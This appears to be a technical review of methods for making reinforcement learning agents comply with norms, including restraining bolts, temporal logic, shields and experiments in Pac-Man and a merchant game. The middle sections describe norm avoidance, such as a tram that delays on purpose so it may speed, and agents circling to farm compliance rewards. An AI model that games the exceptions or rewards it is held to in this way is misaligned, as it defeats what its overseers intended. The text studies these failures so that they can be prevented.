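Neufeld considers it ideal that the merchant is willing to commit one violation to avoid two. This makes sense when a norm is meant to keep some kind of event rare. A regulator who limits a factory's emissions would presumably prefer one breach this month to two next month. But other duties seem to apply on each occasion separately. Many people would say that a doctor may not lie to one patient today to avoid lying to two others next week. The later violations are also only predictions, which may be wrong or out of date by the time they matter, while the violation now is certain.

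The experiment does not quite test this issue, because the norms forbid being in a dangerous area but not stepping into one. The merchant therefore never chose a forbidden action when a lawful one was available. It made a lawful move into one deadlock to avoid two others. If the norms also forbade stepping into a dangerous area, the three-step rule could still select that step.

A designer who objects to this could reverse the first two steps, so that the agent minimizes immediate violations first and uses compliance values only to break ties. Running the filter with an NGRL agent has a similar effect. The self-driving car would still take the long route, since neither route breaks a norm at the start and the long one has the higher compliance value. But the agent might no longer minimize the expected non-compliance count.

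### Where counting goes wrong

The name "expected non-compliance count" is slightly misleading, because it counts the steps at which the agent breaks at least one norm, however many it breaks. Suppose an agent in a deadlock can either break three norms at once and escape, or break one norm now and another at the next step. The first option has a compliance value of −1 and the second −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so the agent chooses the first and breaks three norms instead of two. The violation count cannot prevent this because the compliance values are not tied.

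This could also undermine a contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose escaping always took the merchant straight out of danger, but after unloading it needed another step to leave. Escaping would break two norms in a single step, with a value of −1, while unloading and then leaving would break the ban on dangerous areas twice, with a value of −1.9. The merchant would therefore escape, despite its duty to negotiate. If the first two steps of the rule were reversed, it would unload.

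Another solution is to make the penalty proportional to the number of violations. The merchant would then receive −2 for fighting and −1 for unloading, and breaking three norms at once would result in a larger total penalty than breaking one at each of two steps. Alcaraz describes NGRL as if its second reward already worked this way. Neufeld considers graded penalties but worries that they would bring back the problem of choosing their sizes. That worry is justified if different norms have different penalties, but if every violation has the same penalty, the proof that the penalty's size does not matter still holds, so it needs no tuning under strict ranking.

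A plain count still depends on the wording of the norms. If a traffic code bans trespassing and separately bans ignoring signs, a car that enters a private road past a "no entry" sign commits two violations. If the code has a single ban on unlawful entry, the same act is one violation. Two norms that forbid exactly the same thing count only once, because the set of violations contains statements, not norms.

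Counting violations also ignores how serious each one is. Suppose a car that cannot stop in time must either hit a pedestrian or swerve across a solid line onto the pavement. If hitting the pedestrian breaks one norm and swerving breaks two, and each takes a single step, the three-step rule makes the car hit the pedestrian.

Ranking the norms does not always solve this, because the superiority relation applies only to rules with opposite conclusions. Suppose a hospital robot has to answer an alarm and update a patient's record at the same moment, and the designer has ranked the alarm higher. These duties do not contradict each other, so the prover derives both. The robot can perform only one, so the violation count is 1 either way, and the task reward determines which it performs, despite the ranking. Neufeld suggests weighted violations for such cases but leaves them to future work. A related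 approach gives each norm its own punishment.

### Speeding to the hospital

When the superiority relation does apply, the agent can satisfy the higher-ranked norm without any penalty for breaking the lower-ranked one. Neufeld questions whether this is always right. Suppose one norm forbids exceeding the speed limit, and a higher-ranked norm requires drivers to speed when taking their dying child to hospital. In such an emergency, the prover derives a duty to speed and can no longer derive the ban. The penalty is 0 for speeding and −1 for keeping to the limit. The violation count does not change this, because an overridden ban is not in the set of violations.

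Neufeld thinks that a driver who had no control over the emergency should not receive a penalty for speeding. But if the agent's own actions caused the conflict, some penalty might be appropriate whatever it does next, to discourage it from getting into such situations. Without that penalty, a driver who caused the emergency by neglecting to give the child its medicine would have the same compliance value as one who gave it. The 2022 paper leaves open how to distinguish these cases.

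Alcaraz discusses a more deliberate form of the problem, called norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around a norm by triggering an exception to it. One example is a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. If the tram waits at a stop for extra passengers, it earns more reward and makes itself late, so it can then speed without breaking the norm. The task reward encourages this, and the penalty does not discourage it because it is 0 when no norm is broken.

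To detect such behaviour, Alcaraz has the agent learn an additional value, Q_D(s, a, n), which estimates whether something will defeat norm n after action a. It is 0 if the norm will stay in force and −1 if its defeat is certain. The agent is responsible for the defeat if another available action had a higher Q_D. The tram is responsible because it could have left on time, but a driver is not responsible if their child would have fallen ill whatever the driver did.

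In the simplest version of the method, the agent ranks its objectives in this order:

1. Avoid violating norms that are in force.
2. Avoid acting against norms whose defeat it caused.
3. Maximize the task reward.

Under this ranking, a driver who caused the emergency would still speed, because failing to speed would violate a duty in force.

After the first two objectives, a second version ranks reaching the agent's goals, then complying with defeated norms, and finally the task reward. Suppose a car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. The road is blocked, but there is a longer way around. The first version drives on the pavement, while the second takes the detour to comply with the defeated norm. If there were no detour, the second version would also drive on the pavement, since reaching the destination ranks above complying with a defeated norm.

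A third version excuses an agent that defeated a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal by compliant means. In Alcaraz's example, an agent that manages energy may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. An agent that uses less in order to buy cheap energy is avoiding the norm, but one that uses less because it shared energy with its neighbours may buy from the grid.

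Alcaraz compared the three versions with a policy that maximizes reward alone, using six small environments without chance events. The reward-maximizing policy behaved correctly in one environment, the first version in four, the second in five and the third in all six. These results show that the third version implements Alcaraz's definition of norm avoidance, but not that the definition is right, since the same definition determined which behaviour counted as correct.

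The test for responsibility is very strict: an agent is responsible if any alternative had even a slightly lower chance of defeating the norm. If driving a child to school were slightly riskier than staying at home, a parent who drove would be responsible for any emergency that followed. Alcaraz acknowledges that other definitions of responsibility may suit legal purposes better.

Alcaraz argues that artificial agents should meet a higher standard than people. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly to be allowed outside. A law against this would also have affected people who just wanted a dog, and people have a right to adopt one for either reason. Artificial agents have no such rights, so Alcaraz thinks they should behave ideally as well as permissibly.

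Whether speeding a child to the hospital should carry any penalty depends on how we interpret the speed limit. If the emergency is an exception to the limit, the driver has done nothing wrong, and the penalty should be 0. If the limit still matters but saving the child matters more, a small penalty could be appropriate even though the driver is blameless. Alcaraz doubts that an algorithm can easily distinguish an exception from an outweighed duty without more expert knowledge, so whoever writes the norms would have to specify which one applies.

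## Conflicting norms, deadlines and larger environments

The hospital robot would answer the alarm if neglecting it brought a larger punishment than neglecting the patient's record. Normative restraining bolts allow this by giving each norm its own punishment. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduced them in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), partly to handle norms that the theorem-prover method does not cover, such as duties to do one thing before another or to meet a deadline.

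### Why order requires memory

The non-compliance function R_N,p(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the owner of the private road admits any driver who has first asked at the gatehouse. Two cars are at the entrance and both choose "enter", but only one driver has asked. If the state records only the car's position, s and a are the same for both cars, so the function must penalize both entries or neither, although only one breaks the norm.

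Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give similar examples. A robot should bring coffee only after a request, close every door it opens, and get permission before entering a restricted area. Nobody could write a table of rewards for such rules, because there are infinitely many possible histories.

The remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state records that someone has asked for coffee, a reward for bringing it again depends only on the current state. A designer could do this by hand, for instance with a "has asked" label for the car. But every piece of memory enlarges the state space and slows learning, so the agent should remember as little as possible. If the designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a program can work out what the agent has to remember.

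### A deadline, step by step

Normative restraining bolts use linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the labels that are true at that moment and the action the agent takes. The logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Two of them are enough here:

- ♢p means that p is true at some step.
- p U q means that q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

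For each norm, the designer writes a violation condition, which is a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obligation:

| Kind | What it requires | Violation condition |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | whenever β holds, α holds at the same step | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | once β has occurred, α holds at every step until δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
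| Achievement | once β has occurred, α holds at least once before δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

Wearing a helmet while cycling is a punctual obligation. Keeping a hard hat on from entering a building site until leaving it is a maintenance obligation, and doing the shopping at some point today is an achievement obligation.

In the merchant game, one norm requires the merchant to get from home to the market before sunset. Its violation condition is

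♢(home ∧ (¬market U sundown))

The formula means that at some step the merchant is at home, and from then on it does not visit the market before sunset. A program turns this formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the labels one step at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. This one has three states, called "idle", "pending" and "violated".

| Automaton state | Labels at this step | Next automaton state |
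|---|---|---|
| idle | home, sun still up | pending |
| idle | home, sun down | violated |
| idle | anything else | idle |
| pending | sun down | violated |
| pending | market, sun still up | idle |
| pending | anything else | pending |

The table shows that, under the formula, a merchant who reaches the market at the step when the sun sets is too late, and one who is at home after dark breaks the norm immediately.

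Suppose the merchant leaves home, stops for wood and ore, and is still on the road at sunset. Neufeld and colleagues set the punishment for breaking this norm at 50.

| Step | Labels | Automaton | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | idle → pending | 0 |
| 2 | tree | pending | 0 |
| 3 | rock | pending | 0 |
| 4 | sundown | pending → violated → idle | −50 |
| 5 | market, sundown | idle | 0 |

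The agent's own state now includes the state of the automaton. A merchant standing at the rock with the duty pending is in a different state from one standing there after a visit to the market, so it can learn to hurry in the first case only. With N norms, the enlarged state is (q₁, …, q_N, s), where qᵢ is the state of the automaton for norm i. The reward is

R′(q₁, …, q_N, s, a) = R(s, a) − (the sum of rᵢ over every norm i whose automaton has just reached "violated")

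where R is the task reward and rᵢ is the size of the punishment for norm i. This is an ordinary MDP again, so ordinary Q-learning works. In Neufeld and colleagues' test, the merchant learned to take a shorter and less profitable route that reached the market by sunset.

In step 4 of the example, the automaton returns to "idle" as soon as it registers the violation. Without this reset it would stay in "violated" forever, because a formula that begins with "eventually" remains true once it becomes true. The agent would then receive the punishment at every later step, whatever it did. After its first unavoidable dangerous area, for example, the merchant would have no reason to avoid a second one. Automata for punctual and achievement obligations therefore return to their initial state. The automaton for a maintenance obligation returns to the state just before the violation, because the obligation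 is still in force, so a builder who takes off the hard hat is punished again at every step until it is back on.

### Why punishments replaced rewards

The original restraining bolt, introduced in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), gives an agent extra reward when it satisfies one of a set of temporal formulas that describe desirable behaviour. It is named after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. In the paper's example, a robot waiter at a party must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack and give no alcohol to minors.

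The bolt can use a separate description of the world, so the robot's own sensors do not have to register anyone's age. But the robot must be able to see the states of the automata. Otherwise, as De Giacomo and colleagues point out, it could not behave differently towards a guest who has already had a drink.

Rewarding an agent for satisfying a conditional norm can encourage it to delay. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car rewarded for satisfying the rule gets the reward at every step when no pedestrians are around. It can therefore earn more by taking longer to arrive.

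Neufeld and colleagues found this in experiments, where their agents went round in cycles to collect rewards for compliance. They also worked out an example in which no reward is the right size. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, and a rule forbids taking wood. Each piece of wood or ore earns 50 points when the merchant extracts it and 100 when it reaches the market. Complying earns r points per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. They compare three policies:

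- The merchant takes only ore and goes to the market.
- It takes ore and wood and goes to the market.
- It stays in the dangerous area and makes hopeless attempts to escape until the game ends, 15 attempts later, with a loss of 50 points.

The first policy beats the second only if r is above 103.1, and it beats the third only if r is below 60.0, so no reward lets it beat both.

The calculation assumes that the merchant loses one step's reward when it takes wood. Under the original bolt, the formula stays false after a violation, so the merchant would also lose all its later rewards for compliance. The first bound then falls to about 22.0, and a reward of 40 would work if the merchant couldn't waste a few steps on escape attempts and then do its job. Counting steps as the paper does, that policy is better than the first whenever r is above 21.6. So the example still has no suitable reward,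 though only by a narrow margin.

Punishments remove the upper limit. If the merchant loses r points for taking wood and earns nothing for complying, the first policy is worth 75.4 points and the third −10.3. Any punishment above 103.1 makes the merchant comply and finish its task. The non-compliance function in the earlier version of NGRL has the same advantage because it is never positive.

An agent can still avoid punishment by doing nothing useful. When Neufeld and colleagues later gave the merchant only one norm, a ban on entering dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out, because every route out passed through a dangerous area.

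### A separate punishment for each norm

Separate punishments directly address the pacifist merchant's choice between fighting and unloading. The 2024 version sets the punishment at 5 for being in a dangerous area and at 120 for failing to unload during an attack there. A merchant that fights receives both punishments, 125 in total, while one that unloads receives only the 5, so the agent can tell which violation is worse without counting violations. The trained merchant unloaded in the first area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second.

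The size of each punishment can also reflect how serious the violation is. A car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve illegally onto the pavement will swerve if the punishment for hitting the pedestrian is much larger than those for the two violations involved in swerving.

A strong permission becomes a reward that cancels a penalty. In one test, taking wood carries a penalty of 100, but a merchant that has no wood yet may take some. The bolt contains a second formula that gives a reward of 100 in this exceptional case, so taking the first piece of wood has no net effect on the reward from the norms. The trained merchant took wood exactly once.

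This arrangement works only if exceptions do not overlap. Suppose another permission allowed the merchant to take wood in winter. A merchant without wood in winter would meet both conditions, receive 200 points and lose 100, for a net gain of 100 points for something the norms merely allow. In defeasible deontic logic, a second permission would make no difference once the first had defeated the ban.

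The 2024 paper has no method for choosing the size of each punishment. Neufeld and colleagues set the sizes by trial and error, which becomes harder when norms conflict, because raising one punishment can make the agent break another norm.

### Deriving the punishments from a ranking

A designer may not know how many points a violation should cost but may well know which norms matter more. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), compute the punishments from such a ranking. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. They extend the compliance MDP so that it has one reward for each norm as well as the task reward:

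( −R₁, −R₂, …, −R_N, R )

Here Rᵢ is 1 when the agent breaks norm i and 0 otherwise. The states include the automata, as before.

If the norms never conflict, one policy can keep the discounted number of violations of every norm as low as possible. If they do conflict, policies are selected by going through the norms in order of rank. The first step keeps the policies that do best on the highest-ranked norm in every state, the second keeps those among them that do best on the second norm, and so on. A policy that remains after every step always exists and is called a prioritized compliance policy.

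The algorithm then finds punishments that make an ordinary agent learn this policy:

1. It runs convex hull value iteration to find the values of all policies that are optimal for some set of punishments.
2. It picks out the values of the prioritized compliance policy.
3. It solves a linear program for the smallest total r₁ + … + r_N at which this policy has a higher weighted sum than every other policy on the list.

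In a game with a single starting point, the third step only has to compare the policies' values there.

In the main test, the merchant's highest-ranked norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its second-highest is to stay out of dangerous areas. These norms conflict because the only way to the market leads through one dangerous area. The trained merchant went through that area but avoided a second one, although the route through it had more resources.

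The punishments that produced this behaviour are 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm has the smaller punishment. This is possible because a punishment only has to add the incentive that the task reward lacks. The merchant already earns points for bringing goods to the market, so it probably needs little extra incentive to get there, while the task reward draws it towards the second dangerous area. The sizes of the punishments therefore do not show how much each norm matters, and they may be wrong for any other task.

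For the pacifist norms, the algorithm found that punishments of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, so the hand-picked values of 5 and 120 were almost twice as large as necessary. Oversized punishments are harmless here, but when norms conflict, they could reverse the intended priority.

This experiment, mentioned earlier, needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms, and computing the two punishments took about two and a half hours on one processor core. Memory use and computing time would rise steeply with more norms, because each norm multiplies the number of states by the number of states in its automaton. Ten norms with three-state automata could multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, although many of the combinations would never occur.

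Keeping the norms as separate objectives also lets a designer turn one off without retraining. The agent has a set of Q-values for each norm, so it can leave one set out of the weighted sum while that norm is suspended. In one test, a permission to take wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree without touching it, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

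Suspending a norm changes the agent's choice at the current step, but the stored values still come from training under the old norms. A merchant that could earn more by waiting for the permission would not necessarily learn this from those values. According to the paper, a designer may need to solve the linear program again after such a change, but not repeat the computationally demanding first step. The paper does not prove that the agent's behaviour is then the best possible under the new norms.

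### Back to a single reward

A table with an entry for every state and action is impractical in a large environment, and the automata make the table even larger. In the 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues therefore combine normative restraining bolts with two methods based on neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a description of the state and estimates the Q-value of each action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that gives each action a probability, and it limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

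Both networks receive the states of the automata as extra inputs. Each automaton state has its own input, which is 1 when the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. The networks can therefore react to a pending deadline just as they can to a nearby ghost.

Standard software for deep reinforcement learning works with a single reward, so Neufeld and colleagues return to the 2024 scheme and subtract the punishments from the task reward. This keeps much of the compliance MDP. The designer still writes the task reward without regard to norms, and the penalties come from a separate, readable list of violation conditions. Forbidden actions remain available during training. The learned values of earlier decisions still reflect later punishments, so the agent can learn to avoid deadlocks. Using a single reward also prevents the error that left a compliant car driving in circles.

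But the agent no longer has a separate value for compliance, so it cannot rank compliance above the task, and nobody can suspend a norm without retraining the agent. The size of the punishment also matters again, because if it is too small, the agent can gain more task reward from breaking a norm than it loses in punishment.

All three versions of normative restraining bolts also drop the theorem prover. This makes training faster, since the agent only has to look up the next state of each automaton. But the bolts contain only regulative norms, so a program cannot derive a ban on eating ghosts from a duty of benevolence. The designer has to write out the ban and supply a label that marks when Pac-Man has eaten a ghost.

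### Finding the punishments by search

Convex hull value iteration is not feasible for a Pac-Man maze, so the 2026 method searches for punishments by trial and error. A program proposes a set of punishments, trains agents with them, measures the agents' behaviour and uses the results to choose the next set. For each group of norms, Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials with punishments between 50 and 5,000. In each trial, they trained five agents and tested each one for 1,000 games.

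The search needs a rule for deciding which behaviour is best. A strict ranking would bring back the car that never leaves its garage, so the authors let the designer define a score, and they call a policy that maximizes it "approximately ideal". Their own scoring rule is

ζ = (average return ÷ highest possible return) + b^w(1) · c₁ + … + b^w(N) · c_N

The number cᵢ measures compliance with norm i, from 0 if the agent breaks the norm as often as possible to 1 if it never does. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The base b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. If b is large enough, the rule gives the same result as a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues use b = 10, which is low enough for a large gain on a minor norm to outweigh a small loss on a major one.

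Suppose two policies earn the same return, and a major norm of rank 2 and a minor norm of rank 1 apply. Policy A has a compliance of 0.95 with the major norm and 0.90 with the minor one, while policy B has 0.96 and 0.70. With b = 10, the norms contribute 100 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.90 = 104 to A's score and 103 to B's, so A scores higher. If b is above 20, B scores higher because its small advantage on the major norm outweighs its larger disadvantage on the minor one.

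The researchers saw the same pattern when they varied b for two norms in Pac-Man. Higher values slightly improved compliance with the major norm but made compliance with the minor one much worse. A designer still has to choose b, but can do so by comparing violation rates, which are easier to judge than points.

The scoring rule is a weighted sum of the return and the numbers of violations, so in theory the designer could calculate the punishments from it without a search. For a ban on eating ghosts with rank 1, a highest score of 1,795 and at most four ghosts to eat, the punishment would be 10 × 1,795 ÷ 4 ≈ 4,490. The search gave 1,637. A search can still be worthwhile because networks do not learn perfectly, and it tests what agents actually do under each punishment. Here, increasing the punishment reduced violations only up to a point, after which both the violations and the score levelled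 off.

The search was also run on the merchant game as a check. It produced different punishments from the 2025 algorithm, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same behaviour.

The search uses far less memory than the algorithm but takes a lot of computing time. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core. If each agent trained for that long, 100 trials with five agents each would take about 2,500 core-hours, or more than 100 days on one core.

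### Pac-Man with neural networks

The maze in these experiments measures 5 by 18 cells and has 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The points for winning, losing and eating ghosts are the same as before. Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms in different ways:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. Together with "vegan", it makes him vegetarian.
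- "Hungry" requires him to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- "Penalty" requires him to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

After the search had found the punishments, the researchers trained 20 new agents for each setting and tested each agent for 10,000 games. Using new agents avoids crediting the punishments with a result that was partly luck. The table gives averages for agents that received 83 measurements of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts.

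| Norms | Method | "Hungry" violations per game | "Vegan" violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
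| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

With PPO, the vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten from 3.64 per game to about one in every 200 games. The average score fell by about 660 points, from about 1,498 to 839. At 200 points each, the ghosts the agents no longer ate were worth about 728 points, which accounts for the entire loss. The vegan agents otherwise played slightly better than the agents without norms and won more games.

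The DQN agents made more use of the permission to eat blue ghosts than the PPO agents did. The vegetarian DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, about as many as without norms, and 0.05 orange ones. The PPO agents ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game and so scored about 250 points less than the DQN agents. Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO had more trouble using the measurements it received to tell the ghosts apart. The agents in the larger maze of 2022 had failed to use the same permission for a similar reason.

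### Hungry and vegan at once

"Hungry" and "vegan" conflict directly. Once Pac-Man's score approaches 100, he has to either eat a ghost or miss the deadline. "Hungry" ranks higher, so he should eat exactly one ghost per game, early on. The PPO agents came close to this. They missed the deadline in fewer than 4% of games, ate more than one ghost in only 5.6%, and averaged 1.03 ghosts per game.

The DQN agents performed poorly, winning only 18% of games with an average score of 44. They missed the deadline in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so they broke neither norm in about half the games. That is possible only if their score never reached 100 in those games. The deadline depends on Pac-Man's progress, so he can avoid the duty by losing early or by not eating enough food. The published figures do not show whether the agents had learned to do this or had failed to learn the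 game. Either way, a violation count alone would make these agents look better than they are, so a designer should also check how often a deadline is reached.

DQN did much better with the "penalty" norm added, missing the deadline in 12% of games and eating 0.86 ghosts per game. It is not obvious why a duty to stop for a turn would help. The search had chosen new punishments for the larger set of norms, and these may have suited DQN better. The agents had no difficulty with the duty itself, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The DQN agents never broke it, and the PPO agents broke it about three times in 1,000 games.

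The permission to eat blue ghosts resolves the conflict, because eating one satisfies "hungry" without breaking any norm. With all three norms, DQN missed the deadline in 17% of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. A different set of punishments reduced these figures to 8% and 0.05 and lowered the score only slightly, so the search had not found the best punishments for DQN. The search's estimates are noisy because each trial uses only five agents.

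### Learning from images

In another set of experiments, DQN agents received two consecutive greyscale frames of the game instead of the measurements, but still received the states of the automata directly. As vegans, they ate one ghost in about 1,100 games, fewer than the agents that learned from measurements. As vegetarians, they ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as those agents, because scared ghosts turn very pale and their colours are hard to tell apart.

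The "hungry" norm was harder. The agents missed the deadline in 14% of games and won only 65%, although those in the best trial missed it in 7% and won 86%. Neufeld and colleagues report no figures for combinations of "hungry" with other norms, because training did not produce agents that played well. They attribute this to the delay between cause and punishment. An agent is punished immediately for eating a ghost, but it is punished for failing to eat one only when the score reaches 100, many moves after the missed opportunity. They suggest adding small intermediate rewards to guide the agent towards meeting the deadline, but existing techniques for this would need to be adapted to norms.

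Even in these experiments, the automata took their labels from the game rather than from the images, so the agent's punishments were always based on which ghost it had actually eaten. A robot with a camera would need another program to recognize such events.

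## What can be guaranteed about the trained agent

Neufeld's theorems assume that the agent has learned every value exactly. They prove that, under a strict ranking, such an agent follows an optimal maximally compliant policy, which also has the lowest possible expected non-compliance count. The theorems do not cover agents with neural networks.

When a restraining bolt's punishments are picked by hand, even an optimal policy may not minimize violations, according to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025). The 2025 method restores a guarantee by calculating the punishments from a ranking, but only where convex hull value iteration is feasible.

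The theorems do not show whether a particular self-driving car will break the law on its next trip, which is what someone putting it on the road wants to know. There are four reasons for this.

### Learned values are approximate

Small errors in the Q-values can add up. Suppose every learned compliance value is within 0.05 of the correct one. The value for a bad action may be 0.05 too high and the value for the best action 0.05 too low, so the agent may choose an action that is 0.1 worse than the best. If this happens at every step and γ is 0.9, the discounted losses add up to 1, as much as one immediate violation.

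Nobody knows in advance how large a neural network's errors will be. Neufeld and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on the "hungry" and "vegan" norms with the same punishments, and therefore the same best policy, but the DQN agents lost most of their games while the PPO agents won most of theirs. Unless two very different policies are about equally good, at least one of the algorithms learned a policy far from the best one. Schiehl's agents also performed worse in a larger environment than in the small maze.

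### An average does not limit a single run

A compliance value is an average over all possible runs. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that breaks a norm once, at the first step, in one run out of ten has a value of −0.1. So does an agent that breaks no norms in 99 runs out of 100 but breaks one at every step of the remaining run, because the discounted penalties over that endless run add up to −10.

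The value does give some information about single runs. A violation on the nth action adds γⁿ⁻¹ to the discounted count, and earlier violations add more. Therefore

chance of any violation in the first n actions ≤ |V_N(s)| / γⁿ⁻¹

If the compliance value is −0.01, the chance of a violation in the first 10 actions is at most 2.6%. For the first 45 actions, the formula gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Only a value of exactly 0 rules out violations however long the agent runs.

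The PPO agents with the "hungry" and "vegan" norms show how an average can hide bad runs. They ate about one ghost per game on average, as they should, but in 1.6% of games they missed the deadline and also ate a ghost, breaking both norms when they needed to break only one.

### The labels and the formalized norms may be wrong

Every theorem assumes that the labels and the formalized norms are correct. Random errors in the labels do limited damage, since an agent that escapes one penalty in ten can still learn to avoid the penalized action. Systematic errors are worse, because a test that relied on the same faulty labels would not reveal the missing penalties. Neufeld and colleagues expect faulty labels to slow training and lead to worse policies.

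A proof can also be correct when the formalization contains a mistake. In their 2022 study of temporal logic, Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a duty to be environmentally friendly, which forbids it from cutting down a tree if it already has wood. Their formulas could include state labels but not actions, so they described cutting down a tree as being at a tree in one state and at a piece of wood in the next.

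This description also fits a merchant that walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying on the ground. A merchant that provably satisfied the formula would have to avoid this harmless step whenever it was carrying wood.

### The agent breaks norms while it learns

Guarantees about the finished agent do not cover its training, when it has to break norms to learn about the penalties. Searching for suitable penalties leads to more violations. For the "vegan" norm alone, Neufeld and colleagues trained 500 agents for 2.5 million steps each, or 1.25 billion steps in total.

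If the penalty for eating a ghost is less than the 200 points the agent earns for it, the agent still gains by eating one, so training it for longer would only make it better at breaking the norm.

If a designer trains a car in a simulator to avoid real violations while it learns, the designer has to show that what the car learned also holds on real roads.

### Shields

A shield can prevent violations during training as well as afterwards. Neufeld and colleagues describe a probabilistic shield. The designer supplies a specification in temporal logic and a simplified MDP of the environment, including the behaviour of others in it, such as the ghosts. A program uses these to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation, and the shield blocks the actions that are too risky. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's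 choice only if it is unsafe.

For the self-driving car, a shield against trespassing and illegal reversing would block the choice "short" at the start, because in the model everything the car could do afterwards breaks a rule. The car would not have to drive down the one-way street to learn that. If the model is correct and the shield tolerates no risk, the car will not break these rules in any run.

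A shield that tolerates some risk gives a much weaker guarantee. If it allows a 4% risk at each step, the chance of at least one violation in 20 steps can be as high as 56%. If the car starts at the end of the one-way street, no shield can make it comply, because it has no lawful action available.

### Why temporal logic alone is not enough

Temporal logic is a natural language for safety rules such as "never hit a wall". Whether it can represent norms has been controversial. Neufeld and colleagues proved that no formula of linear temporal logic can behave exactly like an obligation. Their proof works by contradiction:

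1. Suppose a formula O(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q holds", and a run satisfies it exactly when the run complies with this duty.
2. The negation ¬O(p, q) then means that p is not obligatory when q holds, which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it and must satisfy ¬O(p, q).
4. A run that complies with the duty therefore satisfies both O(p, q) and its negation, which is impossible.

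The proof requires only that there is at least one duty with which the agent can comply.

A designer can get around this by describing the runs in which no violation occurs. For a single duty, the formula is □(q → p), which means that p holds at every step where q holds. Permissions are harder to add, because a permission should allow runs that were previously excluded, and adding a formula to a specification can only exclude more runs. The designer has to write the exception into the duty itself. For example, "do not turn at a red light" becomes "do not turn at a red light if the turn is unsafe".

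Doing this by hand is tedious when many norms interact, so Neufeld and colleagues automated it. Like the later normative filter, their program runs the theorem prover for every combination of labels. It then forbids those that involve a violation. The program can handle most systems with permissions, priorities and constitutive norms, but it has to run again when a norm changes.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder to handle. Neither full nor weak compliance produced the right behaviour in the pacifist merchant example, and Neufeld and colleagues proved two results that explain why when norms don't conflict. Deleting the contrary-to-duty obligation does not change which runs are acceptable under full compliance, and deleting the original duty usually does not change which runs are acceptable under weak compliance.

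Temporal logic becomes more useful when each violation carries a penalty, as in restraining bolts and the method in Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017). In the 2017 method, each norm consists of a formula and a weight, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest penalty for violations. This settles conflicts between norms, but the agent must know the whole MDP in advance. It must also act at random with a small probability ε to be sure of satisfying its long-term requirements, so its penalty may not be the lowest possible. Neufeld adds that this line of work cannot represent strong permissions naturally and does not account for constitutive norms.

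### Putting a cap on expected violations

A constrained MDP also has a task reward and a separate measure of violations, but the agent only has to keep violations below a fixed limit. The problem is to

maximize V_x^π(s₀) subject to E[ c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here s₀ is the starting state, and c₀, c₁ and so on are 1 at steps where the agent breaks a norm and 0 otherwise. The left side of the inequality is the expected non-compliance count. NGRL makes this count as small as possible, while a constrained MDP allows any count up to the cap d.

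Capping the probability of a violation solves the problem of the car in the garage. If a trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, a cap of 0.00001 lets the car drive. The designer has to choose the cap, but "at most one violation in 100,000 trips" is easier to discuss with a regulator than a weight that converts violations into points.

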